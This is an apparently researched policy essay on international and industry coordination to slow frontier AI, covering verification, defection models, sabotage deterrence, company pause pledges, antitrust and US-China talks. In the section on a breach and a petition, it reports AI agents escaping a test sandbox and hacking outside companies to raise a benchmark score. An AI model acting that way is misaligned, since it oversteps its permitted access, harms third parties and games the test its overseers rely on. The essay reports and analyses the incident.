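Existing ordinary security chips were not designed to withstand a hostile state. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, and that chips nobody could monitor should be switched off. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* estimates that the plan's verification technology would take one to two years to develop. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) found workable ways to verify international agreements on AI, but expected severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

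Governments can pay for research into verification before they agree on anything else. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists this research among measures worth taking under many views of the future. It would give a government the tools to check a treaty if it suddenly wanted one, and only the money would be lost if it later decided against a treaty.

### The defector's head start

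Aarne and Petrie used a simple model to compare two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, chips report what they are running and governments decide how to respond. Under a rules-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden computations, and no party can change the rules without the others' approval.

Let the value of keeping the agreement be 1 and the value of winning a race be U. A race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If it doesn't, the side that defected first wins with probability w. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by defecting if

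U · (1 − p) · w < 1

With U = 1.5 and p = 10 percent, which Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, the agreement is stable as long as the first to defect has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. The table gives this limit for other values.

| Value of winning (U) | Catastrophe risk 10% | Catastrophe risk 30% | Catastrophe risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 74% | 95% | Always stable |
| **2** | 56% | 71% | 100% |
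| **3** | 37% | 48% | 67% |

Two evenly matched rivals each have a 50 percent chance of winning if neither has a head start. If the limit is below 50 percent, a state would do better to race even if its rival noticed at once, so faster detection could not save the agreement. At a 10 percent risk, this happens once U, the value of winning relative to the agreement, exceeds about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie note that U would be between 2 and 10 if states simply wanted as much territory and as many resources as possible. They use 1.5, which assumes that states care a good deal about keeping what they have.

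In the model, defeat by a rival is also no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If defeat were worth half as much as the agreement, the 74 percent limit would fall to 61 percent, because defecting is more tempting when losing the race is less terrible.

The kind of agreement matters because it affects w. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would usually give a defector a smaller head start than one based on rules built into chips, and would therefore be more stable. Built-in rules seem safer because a government cannot simply decide to ignore them, but one side might secretly find a way around them. Its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the rival might need a long time to unlock them. If changing the rules required everyone's approval, the cheat could even block the update that would free its rival. Under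 a verification-based agreement, the rival could switch its chips to forbidden work as soon as it detected the cheating.

Leaving chips unrestricted also makes a collapse more sudden, because both sides would have large numbers of them ready for a race. In the model, this danger raises p and discourages defection, but that would not help if somebody defected anyway. Built-in rules could be better if a few hours of cheating were enough to win or to cause a disaster, because a response after detection would come too late. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find it plausible that a few hours would be enough. Faster progress since then has weakened their argument, because a cheat now gains a larger lead in the same time.

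A country that is ahead has less reason to join. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, it joins under the formula only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. Countries that are behind could offer it better terms. But in Friedman's account of Plan A, the United States, which is ahead, makes the largest concessions.

### Would sabotage keep the peace?

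The deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could begin without solving any of these bargaining problems. Each power would only need to be able to detect a dangerous project and damage it. Large data centres are hard to hide or defend. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see some appeal in the idea, because both sides would slow down as each tried to hold the other back.

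Its success depends on how often sabotage works. In the earlier repeated game, where a permanent victory was worth 50 a round and cooperation was worth 3, patient players held back only if an attempt to win had less than about a 4 percent chance of success. If attempts would otherwise succeed half the time, saboteurs would have to stop about 92 percent of them to deter players from trying. If victory were worth only 10 a round, stopping 56 percent would be enough.

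*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, but would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and could disrupt them. The precedents it cites are the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic research and American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme and, with Israel, on Iran's. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the United States, so none of these cases shows that a nuclear superpower would tolerate an attack on its most valuable industry. The cyberattacks also did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

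Another danger is that a state could mistake an accident for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state to know that its rivals are ready to attack, but they also value cyberattacks that are hard to tell from ordinary faults. Training runs often go wrong without any sabotage, so a government whose run failed might blame an innocent rival and retaliate, just as one mistake can start a cycle of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players.

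Hendrycks and colleagues propose making the threat more predictable. States would explain in advance which projects would provoke an attack and how they would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. They would build data centres far from cities, and inspections would help them avoid attacking ones that only served customers. Later they could install shared off-switches. These measures would help, but rivals would have to negotiate many of them, so the arrangement would become more like a treaty as it became safer.

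Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better security could increase the danger. If AI projects became highly resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, only missile strikes could stop them. Each government would then have to choose between letting its rival continue and risking a war.

The threat of sabotage is probably most useful as a backstop to an agreement with clear limits. Without such limits, a government has to guess how much progress its rival will tolerate, and a wrong guess makes war more likely.

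### An enforcer after all?

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states will break treaties unless they face the threat of force. If so, any plan strong enough to work seems to need an enforcer, and all five plans do involve some coercion. The US government would enforce Amodei's legislation against American companies, as it already does with other laws.

The two treaties go further and would let the United States and China together deny other countries chips, impose sanctions on them and, under Scher and colleagues' draft, bomb their data centres. To a third country, the pair would look much like a hegemonic enforcer. But neither the United States nor China could compel the other without risking a war, so their agreement would have to be self-enforcing. Plan A is meant to achieve this by making defection nearly useless. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance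 State* describes the aim as a "trustless" deal, which neither side could break even if it wanted to.

Other countries may not accept rules that two powers, or a group of democracies, make for them. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, recommends that a body representing more than one coalition, working alongside the United Nations, have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body might win wider consent, but it could hardly restrain the United States or China without both governments' support.

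People who fear an enforcer also fear the monitoring it would need. Several critics of Plan A called its chip tracking Orwellian, which Astral Codex Ten disputes. Few private individuals own anything like 16 H100s, so the tracking would barely affect most people. The objection is stronger against the limits on research proposed by Scher and colleagues, under which officials would interview scientists and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

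### The price of delay

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Whether delaying advanced AI is worthwhile depends on how much the delay would lower the risk of human extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by 0.75 points. Someone who puts the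 risk at 10 percent and thinks careful work could halve it would find a ten-year delay well worthwhile, unlike someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand or expects a slowdown to leave it unchanged.

How much people give up under a plan also depends on what it allows. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models and would exempt research on specific applications such as drug discovery. Plan A allows much more. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, the average person's wealth grows about 200-fold in the 2030s despite the plan's limits.

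A badly designed slowdown could have most of the drawbacks of a good one and few of the benefits. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates the chance of a great future at 95 percent with ten years of Plan A carried out well, 50 percent with ten years of simple limits on computing, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are guesses by a supporter, and 95 percent seems very high for a plan that two rival governments would have to follow for a decade. But there is a sound reason for the gap between the two slowdowns. Simple limits on computing would hold back safety research along with everything else, because regulators couldn't tell the two apart.

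## What AI companies have promised and done

AI companies would have to carry out much of any plan governments chose, so their record is some guide to how it would go. Since 2023 the leading companies have signed statements, offered to slow down if others did, and occasionally given something up. As Kydd argued about states, a real sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity, because a company that meant to keep racing could sign statements and make offers as readily as a sincere one.

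### Promises to pause

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no laboratory paused (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said that a slower pace would be better but that they could not slow down alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

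A month later Anthropic changed its own rules to match. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework dating from September 2023, had set out the safeguards the company needed at each level of AI capability. If they were not ready, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*), whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review.

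Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

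Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. They have a point, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing has serious drawbacks, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because of the drawbacks pausing might have. Anthropic's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since in a prisoner's dilemma an unconditional promise to slow down gives the other side no reason to slow down. But the episode shows that a commitment is weak when the company that made it can rewrite it. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

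In June, Anthropic said in an essay on AI systems that build their own successors that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A conditional commitment can change a rival's choice, but Anthropic's wording, "we expect that we would", is weaker than a promise. Felstead notes that Anthropic also wanted several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. Nobody could meet those conditions in 2026, so the offer has not yet required Anthropic to slow down or pause.

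### A breach and a petition

On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* later described a pause in parts of OpenAI's frontier development. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reports that OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased prototype involved.

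OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals, so its action is better evidence than any statement. But the company had just had an alarming accident, and it had never planned to release the prototype. Like the chemical companies that reduced explosions more than pollution, it held back where the danger most directly threatened the company itself. In early September, about six weeks after disclosing the breach, it released a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra.

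The breach also tested an older promise in OpenAI's safety policy, to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the breach might have crossed that line, but that by late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. A company that decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold can avoid pausing without formally breaking such a promise.

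The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came a week after the disclosure. Its signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and several of Anthropic's founders. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), 1,324 people had signed by August 2. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

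None of them promised to do anything, and the statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause. Still, nonbinding statements can help if the companies are in a stag hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted the laboratories to start working out how to coordinate before the government got involved.

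### Agreement in September

On September 12 Amodei published his plan for pacing, and other AI executives replied the same day (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Within an hour Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. That evening Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work.

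None of the three replies specified a speed, so nobody can tell whether a company is breaking its word when it releases a new model. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposals were either an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit or an election stunt.

Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This was the nearest thing to a sacrifice that day, since it meant giving up a large and early source of money. But delaying a stock market listing does not slow the training of models, and by the end of the month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of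 accelerating ambition*).

### The White House Accord

On September 29 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee hears from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

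The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu reported that Sacks treated the work as finished, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". The Accord also repeats part of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in which companies promised under President Biden to have their models tested by people inside and outside the company.

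The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies and the government agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

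The companies could comply fully with the Accord and still race, because it does not limit how fast capabilities grow. They would also learn little about each other, because an auditor reports to the board of the company it has audited, whereas the nuclear operators' institute read out every plant's grade to all the chief executives. However, the six companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings could lead to stronger rules.

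### Evaluators and secrets

Anthropic went further than the Accord in one respect by promising to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November, Amodei said the evaluators had begun work.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators can be independent. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have power because the government sends them. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries from the company's backers, they depend on those backers, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop. These are good reasons to have a public body appoint and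 pay the evaluators. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, but a legal requirement would not by itself settle who pays them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. On December 5, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but they announced no pause. Two days before the statement, the White House repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external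 auditor*.

Two fierce rivals are therefore withholding the same kind of result, much as American physicists withheld fission results in 1940 while continuing their research. Neither company sells ways to break encryption, so they probably lose more scientific credit than revenue by restricting the findings.

| Commitment | Condition | Who checks | Cost to the company | Kept so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
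| **Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause** | Safeguards not ready | Anthropic | High if it ever applied | Dropped in February 2026 |
| **OpenAI's promise to pause at "critical" risk** | Risk reaches that level | OpenAI | High if it ever applies | Disputed since the July breach |
| **Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow or pause** | Rivals verifiably do the same | Nobody yet | None until rivals act | Condition not met |
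| **Anthropic's embedded evaluators** | None | The evaluators | Small | Yes, work has begun |
| **The Accord's teams and auditors** | None | Each company's auditor and board | Small | Deadlines still ahead |
| **Restricting cryptographic findings** | None | The two companies | Mostly scientific credit | Too early to tell |

The record is not encouraging, because only the commitments that are easy to keep are in force or on schedule. The harder ones have lapsed, are in dispute or depend on conditions that nobody has met.

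### Business as usual

Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November, two months after Amodei's essay. The release does not contradict the essay, in which Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given release has been paced.

On November 19 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest stock market listing on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. In a leaked version of its prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was sincerely worried, but not enough to delay going public. The listing adds shareholders who could lose money if Anthropic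 slowed down, though it does not prove that the company will refuse to do so.

Companies have also lobbied against legal requirements similar to their own promises. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A few weeks later, OpenAI signed an accord that called for outside audits but did not require them. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

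Some employees decided that working from inside the companies was not enough. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Giving up a job is a bigger sacrifice than signing a petition, so these departures are stronger evidence of sincere concern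 than the July signatures. Most of their colleagues stayed, however, so the departures are weaker evidence about the companies themselves.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the promise it had dropped in February. Anthropic may attract more of this criticism than its rivals partly because it promised more, which would give other companies a reason to promise less.

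### A race to the top?

Anthropic defends its strategy by arguing that a successful and careful company leads others to raise their standards, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". His evidence comes mostly from hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. There is also some public evidence, as safety policies like Anthropic's became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI.

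Mowshowitz likes the hiring effect but suspects that it can mislead, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practices it is known for, whatever their real reasons. Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the race. He says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record shows that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

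The good practices that have spread between companies are mostly easy to copy, such as publishing a safety policy. Anthropic's promise to pause was harder to keep than the rest of its policy, and the company dropped it partly because of competition. Companies may also copy each other in weakening their commitments. In February, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep its own.

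### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law would be an obstacle for companies that wanted to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning they accept no justification. A joint pause could fall into this group because it is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

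Felstead shows how the legal risk depends on a scheme's design. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement to prosecute. If the companies sign a pact, a court could condemn it without considering their reasons. Each company could instead contract separately with one auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The features that would make a pact hold, such as verification and penalties for defection, would also help prove in court that an illegal agreement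 existed.

Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI companies could argue that the risk of catastrophe makes their case different, but the litigation might take years, and they could have to pay triple damages if they lost.

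The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, helps lead the task force that oversees the Accord (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). His role probably makes a federal case over the companies' safety meetings less likely, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Federal agencies could state in guidance that courts should judge good-faith safety work under the rule of reason, as Lawfare has proposed. Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk by ordering developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring.

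Antitrust law helps explain why AI companies have not signed an agreement on the pace of AI development. But the law allows a company to slow down on its own, so it does not explain why none has done so for long.

### Who gains from pacing?

Critics also suspect the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei to a drug maker that designs an approval process so expensive that no cheap copy can reach the market. It objects to his proposal to let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, and to the restrictions it expects on open models, which anyone can download. Four days before the employees' statement, Microsoft and other companies had published a letter defending open models. According to Willison, it argued that relying on a few closed providers would weaken competition.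 OpenAI signed that letter and also endorsed the employees' statement.

Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, replies that all the signatories he knows are sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he suggests that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter rules for smaller companies not at the frontier, and Anthropic says it has never called for a ban on open models.

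A rule can protect its author or make the public safer whatever the author's motives, so its effects matter more than those motives. Requiring expensive tests of every developer would burden small ones most. A cap on the capability of the most advanced models would hold back the leaders while others caught up. If every company slowed by the same proportion, the leaders would stay in front. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage would make an agreement easier for the leading companies to accept, but it also gives their competitors a fair reason to want someone else to write the rules.

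## What governments have agreed and done

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and each meeting produced some agreement about AI. None of these agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI.

### From Geneva to Beijing

Fudan University traces the official U.S.-China talks on AI to a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that session as "setting up the table" and says it produced no major agreement.

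Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure, because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and so neither gave anything up. It also included no way to verify compliance. It may still have been worth making, because a government that thinks its rival has automated its nuclear forces has a reason to automate its own.

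Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They resumed after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results of the visit. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* pointed out that neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned the two countries' competition over technology.

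### Two texts of one agreement

The new dialogue began in September as part of the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Keohane would see an advantage in this, since a government that breaks its word on AI would also put its trade deals at risk. But a tariff dispute could stop the AI talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027.

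Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on the last night, and Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both documents, which differ slightly.

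| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Warning channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, but the Chinese text uses "AI". That difference probably has no practical effect. A more serious problem is that neither text defines an "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026,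 *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is hard to say whether the July breach by OpenAI's agents would have qualified.

A working channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could warn Beijing before Beijing mistook the attack for a military operation. But a government secretly breaking an agreement would not use the channel to report itself, so the channel would not help others detect deliberate cheating sooner.

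According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), an October commentary by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), Chinese negotiators ran short of time in September and left the details for November. The commentary proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. They would also decide what should happen to a side that failed to report an incident, which would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy.

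### November in Shenzhen

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on November 10 that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected them to try to prevent misunderstandings.

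Trump and Xi met on November 19 at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's broader position, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), was that the two countries should work together against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

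Bessent first said the military pledge covered "any" military decision, but then spoke of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation". The narrower version would let a drone choose its own target as long as a person had ordered the attack, which the first version would rule out. Requiring that humans be "involved" is also weaker than the human control that Biden and Xi had agreed on for nuclear weapons, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved. Nobody outside the armed forces could tell whether even that had happened. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

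It is unclear whether the separate round of talks planned for November took place. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the talks as scheduled for that month in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), and no account of a session has come to light. The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as that round. There is no sign that they have settled the details left over from September. Abiri thinks the dialogue should move on to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because incident reports help only after something has gone wrong.

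### Chips and copied models

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Both countries had relaxed some of their trade restrictions by the time of the Beijing summit, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The United States allowed sales of some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. Shortly after the summit, Washington reportedly approved about ten large Chinese buyers for the H200, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan*.

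By November the Chinese had ordered few of them. Bessent said this was because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also cover data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. About a week later the United States blacklisted several Southeast Asian companies, including one linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, Caixin reported.

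In Roussel and colleagues' model, a comfortable lead allows a pause, so supporters of the controls can argue that preserving the American lead makes restraint safer. But the controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count, and Chinese experts already see American policy as containment. The controls therefore probably make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but make a joint slowdown with China harder. The United States benefits from being able to slow down safely only if it gives up some of its lead to work on safety. Bessent instead describes the lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is a reason to extend it.

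The two governments also disagree about whether Chinese companies are stealing American work. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

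If the American official is right, the usual argument against an American slowdown loses some of its force, because a follower that learns mainly from the leader's newest models will have less to learn from when the leader slows. The follower could still use the pause to catch up with models that already exist. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a government that believes its rival steals technology is less likely to trust that rival's promises about technology.

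Meanwhile the United States and China are both expanding their AI industries. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. China set up a state semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. In August 2025 it adopted the "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI devices and agents through more than 70 percent of the relevant markets by 2027. These investments increase what each country would give up by slowing down.

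### Why neither government slows down

American officials mostly argue that the United States cannot slow down because China would not. A player in a stag hunt reasons the same way when they doubt the other hunter will cooperate. The natural response would be a commitment to slow down if the other side does, but neither side makes one in the September texts.

Trump also gave a different reason in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Someone who wants to lead for its own sake might keep racing even if China stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and better verification would not change his mind. American officials often use both arguments together, so it is hard to know what the government would do if it could be sure that China would stop.

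Warnings about losing control of AI have grown stronger in Chinese official writing. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

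China would gain from rules that held back the leader, so its warnings could be both sincere and self-serving. The essay is better evidence of sincerity than a speech to foreign diplomats, because party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance. Since 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Those rules are largely about political content. They show that Beijing will sometimes delay its own companies' products, but not that it would delay a model that could give it a military advantage.

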